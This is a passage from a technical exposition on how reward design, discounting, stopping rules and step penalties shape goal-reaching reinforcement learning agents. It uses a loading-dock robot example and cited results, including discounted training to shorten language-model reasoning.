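If the designer wants the agent to remain in the goal, the training objective has to reward that. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* builds on an earlier method that trains agents to minimize the time until they first reach the goal. Control theory predicts that such agents will use full power all the way, because slowing down would delay arrival and nothing after arrival counts. The new method instead measures the time until the agent begins a run of k consecutive steps in the goal, so setting k = 1 gives the old objective.

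Strictly speaking, this is a k-in-a-row rule that favours early runs, while total dwell time is what the researchers want to increase. They connect the two with a lower bound. For an episode of H steps,

average time in the goal ≥ (1 − p) × (H − average T)

Here T is the number of steps before the first run of k begins, or H if there is no such run. At each step of the episode, there is some probability that the agent is outside the goal given that its run has already begun, and p is the largest of these probabilities.

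Once the run begins, H − T steps remain, and at each of them the agent is in the goal with probability at least 1 − p. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, the run begins after 200 steps, and p is 0.1, the agent spends at least 0.9 × 800 = 720 steps in the goal on average. If p is close to 1, the bound guarantees almost nothing, however early the agent arrives. The proof doesn't show that a larger k makes p smaller, so evidence for that has to come from experiments.

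The researchers tested this on simulated bodies in episodes of 1,000 steps. With k = 1, a humanoid's any-time success rate rose from below 40% with a 4-layer neural network to 100% with a 32-layer one, but its time in the goal remained negligible because it lunged at the target at full speed and fell over on arrival. A larger network also raised a robot arm's success rate at pushing a cube to a target from about 40% to 90%, but the cube spent almost no time there because the arm hit it so hard that it slid past. In both cases, the agent became much better at its objective but no better at staying in the goal.

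With k = 32, the humanoid slowed as it approached the goal, kept its balance and spent nearly 600 of the 1,000 steps there. With k = 20, the arm came close to the best possible result on both measures.

Not every body needed the change. With k = 1, a four-legged "ant" overshot the target slightly, turned round and still spent more than 800 steps in the goal. How much an any-time objective harms performance in practice depends on how easily the agent can recover from arriving too fast.

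The researchers also estimated p directly, from 200 episodes at each setting. At k = 1, p was close to 1 for both the humanoid and the arm. For the arm, it fell to about 0.30 at k = 4 and almost 0 at k = 32, since a cube at rest tends to stay where it is. For the humanoid, it was still near 1 at k = 8 and fell to about 0.75 at k = 16 and 0.43 at k = 32, because standing still takes constant effort. The measured time in the goal was close to the lower bound throughout.

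Rewarding dwell time gets the robot to brake in time, but it also makes the score depend on how early the robot arrives, as the loading-dock example showed. The robot also gains from anything that keeps it in the goal, including guarding the goal.

### Ending the episode at the goal

Ending the episode at the first touch is a simple way to make the any-time rule pass the pair test. A robot that touches the dock then finishes there, so "touched the dock at some step" and "is at the dock at the end" become the same condition. The problematic trajectory, in which the robot visits the dock and returns to the corridor, can no longer occur.

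Theorists often get the same result by making the goal absorbing. In Lei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GCHR*, an agent that reaches a goal state remains there whatever it does, an assumption the researchers make to simplify their analysis. It has the same effect on the any-time rule as ending the episode, but not always the same effect on the score. Lei and colleagues give a reward of 1 for every step in the goal, so an agent that arrives after T steps collects

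γ^T + γ^(T+1) + γ^(T+2) + … = γ^T / (1 − γ)

If the episode ended on arrival, the agent would collect γ^T instead of γ^T/(1 − γ). The factor 1/(1 − γ) is the same for every trajectory, so policies rank the same either way. With a limit of 50 steps and no discounting, the rankings can differ, because an absorbing dock gives 46 points for arriving at step 5 and 31 for arriving at step 20, while ending the episode gives 1 point in both cases. The two versions give the same return if the absorbing state gives no reward, as when the agent loses a point for each step outside the goal and gets 0 inside it. Neither version removes the effect of arrival time when γ is below 1.

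Both devices assume either that nothing matters after the agent first reaches the goal, or that success will last without the agent's help. This assumption fails for the humanoid. The k = 1 objective treats the goal as absorbing, so training ignored anything that happened after the humanoid reached the target. The humanoid fell over when the simulator kept running past that point.

Whether the assumption is reasonable depends on what takes over from the agent. In the longer household tasks of Shukla and colleagues, such as fetching a bowl from a drawer and putting it on the table, the program starts the next skill as soon as the current one succeeds. A robot that would have kept colliding with things after opening the fridge is switched to another skill first, so the any-time rate is more relevant for that skill. But the next skill starts from wherever the last one left the robot, and it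 can spoil what the robot has already done. On two of the three long tasks, the robot completed less than the success rates of the separate skills would suggest, and Shukla and colleagues suspect bad handovers or disturbance of objects that were already in place.

A stopping rule can also unintentionally change what counts as success. The evaluation in *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (2026) was supposed to require robots to meet the goal for 300 consecutive steps, but shared software ended each run at the first step that met it, so meeting the goal once was enough. The paper acknowledges that its results don't show that success would have lasted or that the agent could have stopped on its own. Stopping early could matter in these tasks because later actions sometimes undid earlier progress. In one task, the robot pushed a drawer shut while trying to grasp something.

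A designer can build some persistence into the goal itself. The fridge tasks require the robot to be almost motionless, so a robot that rushes past the target pose doesn't qualify. Since speed is part of the robot's physical state, this condition passes the pair test without a counter. But it doesn't guarantee that the robot will stay still at the next step.

### When the stopping rule depends on the past

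So far, the event that ends an episode has been something visible in the current state, such as being at the dock. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, study episodes that an outside observer can end because of how the agent has behaved up to now. One of their examples is a passenger who takes over from a self-driving car after too much uncomfortable driving. Each action in each state has a cost, which may be negative if the observer likes it. After each action, the observer ends the episode with probability

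ρ(total cost so far − b), where ρ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The number b determines how patient the observer is. Once the observer stops the agent, the agent receives no more reward. If all the costs are zero, the chance of being stopped is the same at every step and affects the agent's choices in the same way as a discount factor.

Suppose a warehouse supervisor watches the loading-dock robot with b = 4, and each scrape against a shelf carries a penalty of 2. A robot with no scrapes has a 1.8% chance of being stopped at each step. After two scrapes, the chance is 50%. The robot is at a junction. One path to the dock takes 2 steps, with a 20% chance of falling into a pit. The other takes 6 steps and has no pit. The robot gets a reward of 1 for ending at the dock and won't scrape anything else on the way.

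| Record so far | Chance of reaching the dock, 2-step path | Chance of reaching the dock, 6-step path |
|---|---|---|
| No scrapes | 77% | 90% |
| Two scrapes | 20% | 1.6% |

At the same junction, the robot should take the safe path if its record is clean and the risky one if it has scraped two shelves. The objective still passes the pair test, because the score depends only on where the robot ends up. The robot's record, like a short deadline, affects which final states the robot is likely to reach but not how those states are scored.

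The supervisor therefore differs from the force limit in the fridge tasks, although both keep a running total of the robot's collisions. Shukla and colleagues include the total in the definition of success, so two identical final states can receive different scores, whereas the supervisor uses it only to decide when to step in. An engineer looking only at the robot's choices could easily mistake one for the other, since either can make a robot with a bad record behave differently from one with a clean record in the same place.

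Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that if an agent under such a supervisor knows the costs, a policy that depends only on the current state, the step number and the total cost so far can do as well as any policy that uses the full history. In their main setting, the agent doesn't know the costs and has to infer them from when the supervisor steps in and when it doesn't, since inaction suggests that the total is still low. On a driving game and a set of small arcade games, agents that estimated the running total this way did significantly better than agents that only received a penalty for being stopped, and better than agents that took past behaviour into account without estimating its cost.

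## Discounting: when earlier success counts for more

Ending the episode at the dock makes the any-time rule pass the pair test, provided every arrival earns the same reward. If the designer also discounts, late arrivals earn less than early ones. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the dock, the episode ends there, and nothing else carries a reward. As before, a run that reaches the dock then scores γ^T, where T is the arrival time, and a run that never does scores 0. The value of a policy is the average over its runs:

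value = E[γ^T × 1{success}]

Here E is the average, and 1{success} is 1 if the robot arrives and 0 if it doesn't. The value also equals the chance of arriving before a random breakdown that has probability 1 − γ at each step. Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, contrast this value with the undiscounted probability of reaching a target, which counts every trajectory that visits the target as 1. Discounted methods, including goal-conditioned ones, give γ^k to a trajectory that first reaches the target at step k.

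The value therefore mixes the chance of success with its speed, and the number alone doesn't separate them. At γ = 0.95, a value of 0.358 could mean certain arrival at step 20 or a 46% chance of arriving at step 5. A high value is more informative. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026), in *SUN*, use the discounted value to measure how reachable a goal is, and show that

chance of arriving within n steps ≥ value − γ^(n+1)

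Runs that arrive within n steps contribute at most 1 each to the average, and later runs contribute at most γ^(n+1). So if the value is 0.7 at γ = 0.95, the chance of arriving within 50 steps is at least 62%.

The average arrival time doesn't determine the value either. A route that takes either 10 or 30 steps, with equal probability, averages 20 steps, like the robot's long route, and is just as certain to succeed. But at γ = 0.95 it scores 0.407, while the long route scores 0.358. Arriving 10 steps early raises the score more than arriving 10 steps late lowers it, so a discounting agent prefers the route with the less predictable arrival time.

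Discounting with γ below 1 can reorder the policies that sometimes succeed, but it still ranks all of them above policies that never do. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same formula with the extra condition that the agent must not enter an unsafe state on the way, so a policy has a positive discounted value exactly when it has some chance of arriving safely.

### The break-even discount factor

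The robot's short route takes 5 steps and works 90% of the time, so it scores 0.9 × γ⁵. The long route takes 20 steps and always works, so it scores γ²⁰.

| γ | Short route | Long route | Better route | Success rate at which the short route would tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.696 | 0.358 | short | 46% |
| 0.99 | 0.856 | 0.818 | short | 86% |
| 0.995 | 0.878 | 0.905 | long | 93% |
| 0.999 | 0.896 | 0.980 | long | 98.5% |

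The last column is γ¹⁵, the factor by which 15 extra steps shrink a reward. At γ = 0.95, the robot should take the short route even if it fell into the pit half the time.

The two scores are equal when γ²⁰ = 0.9 × γ⁵, which gives γ = 0.9^(1/15), or about 0.993. In general, if the quick route succeeds with probability p and the slow one with probability q, the switch comes at

γ = (p/q)^(1 / number of extra steps)

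The robot's choice depends only on the ratio of the routes' success probabilities and the difference in their lengths. If both routes began with the same 100-step corridor, this would multiply both scores by γ¹⁰⁰ and the robot's choice would stay the same.

*Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) points out that when an objective consists of costs, a low discount factor can make the lowest-cost plan ignore a goal that the agent could reach. Suppose only the long route is open, driving costs the robot 2 per step, standing still costs 1 per step, and the costs stop at the dock. Without discounting, standing still forever has infinite cost, so the robot drives. At γ = 0.95, standing still forever costs only 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, while driving the long route costs about 25.7, so the robot should never set out. At γ = 0.99, standing still forever costs 100 and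 driving costs about 36.4, so the robot should drive.

### A bound that needs only the time limit

The break-even formula requires the length and reliability of each route, and a designer usually knows neither before training. Adalat and colleagues give a bound that uses only the maximum length of an episode, H. Since a successful run arrives at some step between 0 and H, its weight γ^T lies between γ^H and 1. Averaging over runs gives

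γ^H × probability of success ≤ discounted score ≤ probability of success

The discounted score is never too high, and it falls short of the probability by at most 1 − γ^H. To keep this bias to at most ξ for every policy, it is enough to choose

γ ≥ (1 − ξ)^(1/H)

For H = 20 and ξ = 0.05, that is about 0.9974. The value of ξ also limits how much success the robot can give up. The most reliable policy has a discounted score at most 0.05 below its probability of success, and the policy with the best discounted score scores at least as much. So the chosen policy can be at most 5 percentage points less reliable than the best one available.

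The robot's short route is 10 percentage points less reliable than the long one, so any γ above 0.9^(1/20), about 0.9947, guarantees that the long route scores higher. The long route actually starts to score higher at a lower γ, 0.993. The bound is higher because it also covers the case where the less reliable route succeeds immediately, whereas the robot's short route takes 5 steps.

Longer episodes require γ to be much closer to 1. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the bound guarantees a bias of at most 0.05 only if γ ≥ 0.99995. At γ = 0.99, which Adalat and colleagues use in some of their experiments, the same limit makes γ^H about 0.00004, so the bound guarantees almost nothing.

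Adalat and colleagues recommend setting γ to 1 to maximise the probability of success exactly, since the return stays finite when episodes have to end. One drawback is that values of γ close to 1 can require much more computation. In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) note that the number of iterations one standard method needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), and that the computation needed by some methods that learn without a model of the environment grows with the cube of that quantity. Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the first bound by 10 and the second by 1,000. The other drawback is that with γ = 1 the robot gains nothing by reaching the goal sooner, so it could wait at the start for as long as the time limit allows and still have an optimal policy.

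### Success first, then speed

Sometimes the discount is meant to favor speed. Language models that reason before they answer can use thousands of *tokens* (words or pieces of words), and each one takes time and costs money. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) treats this reasoning as goal reaching. Each token is a step, a special token ends the episode, and an automatic checker gives 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The arrival time is the length of the response.

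In this set-up the state is the whole text so far, so the final state contains the entire trajectory. Two responses of different lengths therefore never share a final state, and no objective can fail the pair test. The test is informative only if we define the final state more coarsely, for example as the model's final answer. A discounted objective then fails, because the same correct answer scores lower after longer reasoning.

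Ayoub and colleagues illustrate the risk with three policies. Policies 1 and 2 always succeed, at step 3 or step 4, and policy 2 is more likely to need the fourth step. Policy 3 always finishes at step 2 but succeeds only with probability p. They don't discount the first step, so finishing at step 2 has the weight γ. If policy 1 needs the fourth step 20% of the time, policy 2 needs it 80% of the time, and p = 0.9, the values are:

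| γ | Policy 1 (reliable, quicker) | Policy 2 (reliable, slower) | Policy 3 (quickest, 90% success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.900 |
| 0.99 | 0.978 | 0.972 | 0.891 |
| 0.93 | 0.853 | 0.816 | 0.837 |
| 0.90 | 0.794 | 0.745 | 0.810 |

Without discounting, policies 1 and 2 tie. With a light discount, policy 1 ranks first because it is quicker, and policy 3 ranks last. At a discount factor of 0.93, policy 3 ranks above policy 2, and below about 0.915 it ranks above both.

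To see why a light discount works this way, write ε for 1 − γ. When ε is small, (1 − ε)^n is close to 1 − nε, so

score ≈ p(1 − ε(L − 1))

where p is now the policy's probability of success and L is the average length of its successful runs. The error is at most ½(H − 1)(H − 2)ε². As ε shrinks towards 0, any difference in p eventually outweighs any difference in length. If two policies have the same p, the ε term decides between them, and the one with the smaller L wins.

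Ayoub and colleagues formalize this in a theorem about *Blackwell optimal* policies, which David Blackwell introduced in 1962 and which are optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1. In problems of this kind, every Blackwell optimal policy maximizes the probability of success and, among policies that do so, has the shortest successful runs on average. The result also holds if the agent can choose only from a restricted set of policies, such as those a particular neural network can represent.

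When the discount is this light, as it is for the robot at γ = 0.999, the best policy is also optimal when judged only by whether it ends at the goal, but the objective still ranks equally reliable policies by speed.

Ayoub and colleagues use the theorem to dispute the view that accuracy and brevity inevitably conflict, but it supports a narrower claim. When several policies tie for the highest accuracy, a light discount favors the one with the shortest responses. If the most accurate policy needs long responses, they stay long under a light discount, and a heavier discount shortens them but reduces accuracy.

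### Why the required discount factor depends on the problem

Ayoub and colleagues show that, for any finite set of policies, the set of optimal policies stops changing once the discount factor γ exceeds a cut-off below 1, called the *Blackwell discount factor*. When episodes have a maximum length H, the difference between two policies' scores is a polynomial in γ of degree at most H − 1. Unless this polynomial is zero everywhere, it crosses zero only a limited number of times, and after the last crossing before 1, the better policy stays better. The highest such crossing over all pairs of policies is a discount factor beyond which no comparison changes.

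For a robot with only the two routes, the cut-off is the break-even value, 0.993. If the short route worked 99% of the time instead of 90%, the cut-off would be 0.9993. If the short route stayed at 90% and the long one took 2,000 steps, the cut-off would be 0.99995. The cut-off moves towards 1 when policies are nearly equal in reliability or very different in speed, so no single value below 1 suits every problem. Palasamudram and colleagues cite a proof that no general translation into discounted rewards preserves even near-optimal choices.

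For a fixed, finite list of problems, the largest of their cut-offs works for all of them, but it can be hard to find. Ayoub and colleagues derive a formula that gives a safe γ from the size of the problem, though it is extremely conservative. For a problem with three states (counting the same situation at two different times as two states), probabilities in multiples of a tenth and a reward of 1, the formula guarantees the right choice only when γ is within about 4 × 10⁻⁵² of 1.

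Some of this caution is unavoidable. Allamigeon and colleagues review constructions with n states in which 1/(1 − γ) must be on the order of 2^(n/3), or about a billion for 90 states. These are worst cases, with rewards chosen to make the problem hard, so they are weak evidence about a typical warehouse. But they show that knowing the number of states isn't enough to pick a moderate γ safely.

Ayoub and colleagues choose γ by trial, lowering it until training accuracy starts to fall below that of an undiscounted model, then keeping the last value before the drop. This is sensible, but it requires training the undiscounted model as well, and accuracy on the training questions may not predict accuracy on harder ones.

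### Shorter reasoning at the same accuracy

The training recipe discounts the reward for a correct answer by γ^K, where K is the number of reasoning tokens, but doesn't discount a separate reward for correct formatting. K excludes the tokens of the final answer because discounting the whole response lowered accuracy on grade-school questions by 0.5 to 1 percentage point in testing. Accuracy fell because the model sometimes left out tags that the checker needed or dropped zeros from long numbers.

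They also penalised large changes to the model between updates. Without this penalty, a model trained to be brief can learn to stop early and lose its ability to reason. They adjusted the number of responses where necessary to give both versions a comparable number of tokens, since shorter responses provide less training data.

The first two models below trained on the kind of questions they were tested on. The other two trained on a separate set of math problems. Lengths are the average number of tokens per response.

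| Model | Test | Accuracy, undiscounted → discounted | Length, undiscounted → discounted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K (grade school) | 91.1% → 91.1% | 218 → 170 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH (competition problems) | 64.8% → 64.6% | 491 → 385 |
| Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 80.9% → 81.1% | 125 → 109 |
| Llama 3 8B | MATH | 24.5% → 24.8% | 328 → 258 |
| Phi-4 | AMC 2023 | 51.0% → 61.0% | 1,134 → 716 |
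| Phi-4 | AIME 2025 | 14.0% → 19.3% | 1,264 → 800 |
| Phi-4 | Minerva | 28.5% → 29.9% | 554 → 318 |
| Phi-4 | Olympiad | 36.9% → 35.7% | 1,060 → 708 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AMC 2023 | 50.0% → 59.5% | 737 → 582 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | AIME 2025 | 10.0% → 10.7% | 891 → 700 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Minerva | 27.2% → 27.4% | 522 → 437 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Olympiad | 35.1% → 34.8% | 798 → 684 |

Responses became 13% to 43% shorter, and accuracy never fell by more than about 1.2 points. The larger gains in accuracy deserve some caution, since Phi-4's improvement on AIME 2025 amounts to fewer than two of the 30 questions.

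For each model and dataset, the table reports the discounted run with the shortest responses among those that matched or beat the undiscounted run's training accuracy. The results therefore show that a suitable γ existed for these models and that its benefits carried over to the test questions, but not that discounting is harmless at every γ. In another experiment, with Qwen3 1.7B on GSM8K, lower values of γ shortened responses further but could reduce accuracy, as the theory predicts.

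Other ways of penalising length have reduced accuracy. *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently* (2025) reports that a 7-billion-parameter model lost 1.7 points of accuracy on GSM8K while using up to 65% fewer tokens, 2.2 points on a set of 500 MATH problems with up to 37% fewer, and 3.3 points on AIME 2024 with 16% fewer. The models and penalties differ from those of Ayoub and colleagues, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but one would expect losses like these from a penalty past the cut-off.

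Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, studied the relationship between length and accuracy more systematically. They trained three models with several length penalties (though not with discounting) at various strengths. In many cases, accuracy rose with length, peaked and then levelled off or fell. One 4-billion-parameter model scored 24.7% on AIME 2024 with responses of about 6,600 tokens, but only 19.5% without a penalty, at over 12,000 tokens. Some shortening can therefore improve accuracy, which may explain a few of the gains in the table, but too much reduces it. The peak isn't universal, since another of the models, trained without a penalty, matched or slightly outperformed its best penalised version.

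Nohara and colleagues also found a benefit to long responses in the same experiments. When they sampled many answers to each question, the most common answer kept getting more accurate as responses got longer, even where average accuracy didn't, because longer reasoning also made individual answers more scattered. The best response length therefore depends partly on whether the user takes a single answer or the most common of many.

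Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, raise two objections to applying one discount to every question. The first is that the model is under the same pressure to be brief on easy and hard questions, even though the hard ones may need far more reasoning. The second concerns GRPO, the training method that Ayoub and colleagues used. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and in its standard form divides the result by the spread of the group's rewards.

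That division can undo the priority of success over speed. Take a group of two correct answers, one with 200 reasoning tokens and one with 220. At γ = 0.9999, their rewards are 0.980 and 0.978. After the division, the gap between them is as large as the gap between a right answer and a wrong one. So when every answer in a group is correct, the update can favor brevity as strongly as it would otherwise favor correctness, even though the objective favors brevity only slightly. The theorem describes the policy with the best discounted score, but it doesn't guarantee that a training method with this step moves towards that policy.

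Kassenaar and colleagues leave out the division and let the model begin each response by choosing one of three modes. In the two brief modes, a correct answer receives a bonus discounted by length. In the long mode, a correct answer receives a reward of 1 whatever its length. On 500 MATH problems, their 1.5-billion-parameter model used 41% fewer tokens than the model they started from, while accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%.

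Their reward adapts the pressure for brevity to the question, but it doesn't strictly put correctness before brevity. In the briefest mode, a correct 256-token answer earns 1.25, so an 80% chance of being right in 256 tokens has the same expected reward as a long answer that is certain to be right.

### When a higher discount factor makes the choice worse

Raising γ towards 1 eventually leads the robot to choose the reliable route, because the undiscounted score is the probability of success. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) gives an example where the undiscounted score is not the probability of success and raising γ has the opposite effect.

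They study tasks in which the agent has to return to a good state again and again, forever, such as a patrol. A common approach is to give a reward of 1 at every visit and discount as usual. Their agent has two actions. Action A certainly leads to a good state that the agent revisits every 2 steps. Action B leads with probability α to a good state that the agent revisits every step, and otherwise to a dead end. Both good states satisfy the task, since all it requires is that the visits never stop. A therefore succeeds with certainty and B with probability α. The discounted scores are

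A: 1/(1 − γ²)  B: α/(1 − γ)

B scores higher than A whenever α > 1/(1 + γ). (Voloshin and colleagues state the condition as α > ½ for every γ, but ½ is only the limit of this threshold as γ approaches 1.) Suppose α = 0.6. At γ = 0.5, A scores 1.33 and B scores 1.2, so the agent chooses A, the reliable option. At γ = 0.9, A scores 5.26 and B scores 6, so the agent chooses B despite its 40% chance of failure. At γ = 0.99, A scores about 50 and B scores 60.

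The problem comes from rewarding every visit, as the dwell-time rule does. With γ near 1, the total reward mostly reflects how often the agent visits the good state, and B's successful runs visit it twice as often. The task requires only that the visits continue forever, so the extra ones shouldn't count.

Voloshin and colleagues fix this with *eventual discounting*, which applies the factor γ only for steps that the agent spends in a good state. The first visit is worth 1, the second γ, the third γ², and so on, however long the agent takes between them. Every run that satisfies the task therefore scores 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). A scores 1/(1 − γ) and B scores α/(1 − γ), so A scores higher for any γ between 0 and 1.

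If the loading-dock robot never leaves the dock once it arrives, eventual discounting gives 1/(1 − γ) whether it arrives at step 5 or step 20. The score depends only on whether the robot ends at the dock, so the long route scores higher at any γ. The robot also has no incentive to be quick, and can wait any length of time before setting off without lowering its score.

In other tasks, the repaired objective can still pay for partial success, because a run may visit good states several times before it fails. Voloshin and colleagues prove that the policy it selects falls short of the highest possible probability of success by at most

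2 × ln(1/γ) × m

where m is the largest average number of good visits that any available policy makes in its failed runs. If m = 3 and γ = 0.99, the shortfall is at most 6 percentage points, and at γ = 0.999 it is at most 0.6. Here a γ closer to 1 does help.

The number m is finite if the problem has finitely many states and actions, but it can be very large, and a designer may not know it. A policy that patrols successfully for a million rounds and then fails would be hard to distinguish, by score or behaviour, from one that never fails. In continuous problems, m can be infinite, and the bound then guarantees nothing.

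The case for the repair depends on this proof, because Voloshin and colleagues' experiments don't compare eventual with ordinary discounting. The experiments test a way of reusing experience during training, on tasks such as driving laps without crashing. A later design, in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), also makes the policy with the highest discounted reward the one most likely to satisfy the task, but doesn't guarantee this for continuous states and actions.

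Palasamudram and colleagues avoid the problem by not using rewards. Their algorithm estimates the environment's probabilities from simulated runs and computes the policy most likely to reach the target. It works in stages, each with more runs and a smaller allowance for error. They prove that, with probability 1, there is a stage after which it produces only optimal policies. That stage depends on how close the second-best policy comes to the best, so a user who doesn't know the environment can't tell when the algorithm has reached it.

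## Step penalties and the price of failure

Two classic ways to encode a goal are to give the agent a discounted reward on arrival and to take 1 point from it at every step until it arrives. With the step penalty and no discounting, a run that reaches the dock at step T scores −T, which is why this objective failed the pair test earlier. Koenig and Simmons (1993), in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, showed that switching from the arrival reward to the step penalty can make an intractable learning problem manageable.

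With discounting, the two encodings are closer than they look. A run that arrives at step T has paid

1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1) = (1 − γ^T) / (1 − γ)

A run that never arrives pays 1/(1 − γ), provided the penalties continue forever. Averaging over runs gives

average cost = (1 − value) / (1 − γ)

where "value" is the average discounted reward on arrival, as in the previous section. A policy with a higher value always has a lower cost, so both encodings rank all policies in the same order. At γ = 0.99, the loading-dock robot's short route costs 14.4 on average and the long route 18.2, and the robot should take the short one, just as it should with a reward on arrival.

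Koenig and Liu (2002), in *The Interaction of Representations and Planning Objectives for Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks*, studied both encodings for robots that can fall into traps such as staircases. If some plan is certain to reach the goal, the highest-scoring plan under undiscounted step penalties is also certain to reach it. With discounting, neither encoding guarantees this.

The encodings differ in how fast an agent learns. Many learning programs estimate how good each action is in each state, and start every estimate at 0. With a reward on arrival, the estimates stay at 0 until the agent first reaches the goal, so until then it moves at random. With step penalties, the estimate for an action drops below 0 once the agent has tried it, so untried actions look better and the agent explores much more systematically.

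Suppose a corridor has 20 rooms, and in each room one action leads onward while the other sends the agent back to the start. An agent that chooses at random needs 20 right choices in a row, which takes about 2.1 million steps on average. *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (Sowerby, Zhou and Littman, 2022) summarises the result that, with step penalties, the number of steps grows at most in proportion to the number of actions times the square of the number of states, which is about 900 here before a constant factor. Koenig and Simmons got the same benefit by changing the initial estimates without changing the rewards, so the benefit comes from how the agent explores and not from what the objective favours.

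Sowerby and colleagues also tested the encodings on a row of 60 states at γ = 0.95. The smallest difference in value between the right action and the wrong one was 0.0024 with a reward on arrival and 0.0485 with step penalties. The second is 20 times the first, which matches the factor of 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20 from the formula above. The agents with step penalties learned faster.

### Minimum-time tasks

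A task with a penalty of 1 per step, no discounting and an episode that ends on arrival is called a *minimum-time task*. Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is the natural encoding for many robot tasks, because people want the robot to arrive as soon as possible. On that view, the objective should depend on arrival time. Someone who asks for a fast delivery is asking for something about the trajectory, so an objective that ignored speed would be wrong.

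They compared three reward schemes on a simulated two-jointed arm that has to move its fingertip to a target:

- a guiding reward, which takes away the remaining distance at each step and gives 1 point per step inside the target
- a contact reward, which gives 1 point per step inside the target and nothing elsewhere
- the minimum-time penalty, where the episode ends only when the fingertip is in the target and almost still.

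Thirty agents were trained with each scheme. The minimum-time agents learned the slowest and most erratically, but they ended up performing best. They reached the target about three times as fast as the others when it was large and about twice as fast when it was small. They also stayed in the target longer, which is odd because the contact reward is given only for time spent in the target.

The likely reason is the requirement to be almost still. Vasan and colleagues note that agents trained with the other two rewards struggled to slow down at the target. The minimum-time agents had to learn to stop, because the penalties continued until they did. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the step penalty from that of a stricter goal. The humanoid described earlier didn't have to be almost still at the target, and it fell over on arrival.

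They then trained two robot arms and two small wheeled robots from camera images, using one to four and a half hours of experience on each. They could predict fairly well whether training would work from how often an untrained robot hit the target by accident, and they took 10 hits in 20,000 steps as enough. On the two arms, they also compared the minimum-time penalty with a guiding reward. The minimum-time agents were again faster and stayed longer, though only slightly.

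The objective that Vasan and colleagues describe is undiscounted, but their training software used γ = 0.99. At that setting the total penalty cannot exceed 100, and arriving at step 600 instead of step 500 adds only 0.4 points to the penalty, compared with 100 without discounting. Discounting makes little difference when the arm arrives quickly and can always try again, but it would matter more in a task with a pit.

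### When failure stops the penalties

If the step penalty is undiscounted and falling into the pit ends the episode, the short route has a total penalty of 5 whether it works or not, and the long route has a total penalty of 20. Neither total depends on the chance of success, so the best policy is to take the short route even if it works only 1% of the time. If there were a second pit one step from the start, the best policy would be to drive straight into it, for a penalty of 1.

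Now suppose the episode and its step penalties continue after a fall until a final step H. The short route's total penalty is 5 with probability 0.9 and H with probability 0.1, or 4.5 + 0.1H on average. The two routes have the same average penalty at H = 155. A designer can get the same effect by adding a one-off penalty for the fall.

| What happens after a fall | Average cost, short route | Cost, long route | Better route |
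|---|---|---|---|
| The episode ends | 5 | 20 | short |
| Penalties continue until step 50 | 9.5 | 20 | short |
| Penalties continue until step 155 | 20 | 20 | tie |
| Penalties continue until step 1,000 | 104.5 | 20 | long |
| The episode ends with an extra penalty of 100 | 15 | 20 | short |
| The episode ends with an extra penalty of 200 | 25 | 20 | long |
| Penalties continue forever | infinite | 20 | long |

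Every row uses the same warehouse, instruction and penalty of 1 per step. The rows differ in how much lower a failed run scores than a successful one. The short route saves 15 steps but succeeds 10 percentage points less often, so the routes tie when a failure scores 150 lower than a success. A bonus of 150 for reaching the dock would have the same effect. If the short route worked 99% of the time, the routes would tie at a difference of 1,500.

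Vasan and colleagues handled time limits so that an arm could not stop the penalties by failing. When an arm ran out of time, they moved it to a new starting position, kept the same target and went on counting, with an added penalty for the reset. With penalties of 1 per step and 20 per reset, an arm that times out three times at 100 steps and then arrives after 25 more steps scores −385.

Designers who write rewards by intuition often get this wrong. In *Tiered Reward*, Zhou, Raman and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of rewards for a small grid with a goal and a square of lava. In every set, lava was worth less than an ordinary square and the goal was worth more. Even so, 90.5% of the sets produced a *dominated* policy, meaning that another policy was, at every step, at least as likely to have reached the goal and no more likely to have hit the lava, and was strictly better at some step.

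Their remedy is a condition on the three rewards:

reward for lava < (reward for an ordinary square) / (1 − γ) < reward for the goal

The middle term is the total discounted reward for wandering on ordinary squares forever. At γ = 0.9 and −1 per step, it is −10. A lava penalty of −5 is milder than that, so an agent that can't find the goal quickly may do best to jump in. The designer may have thought −5 was severe because it is five times the penalty for a step.

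Zhou and colleagues prove that rewards that meet the condition never lead to a dominated policy in any environment. This rules out driving into a nearby pit when the long route is open. It doesn't settle the choice between the robot's two original routes, which still depends on the exact sizes of the rewards. Neither route dominates the other, because by step 5 a robot on the short route is more likely to have reached the dock but also more likely to have reached the pit.

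### Success first, cost second

Researchers in automated planning call these tasks *stochastic shortest path problems*. The agent has to reach a goal at the lowest average total cost in an environment that involves chance. The classic theory assumes that some policy is certain to reach the goal, and that any policy that isn't has infinite cost. *Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Shortest Paths with Dead-Ends* (De Mari Pereira and de Barros, 2026) points out that dead ends can violate the first assumption in practice. If every policy has some chance of ending in a pit where the penalties never stop, every policy has an infinite average cost, so the average can't rank them.

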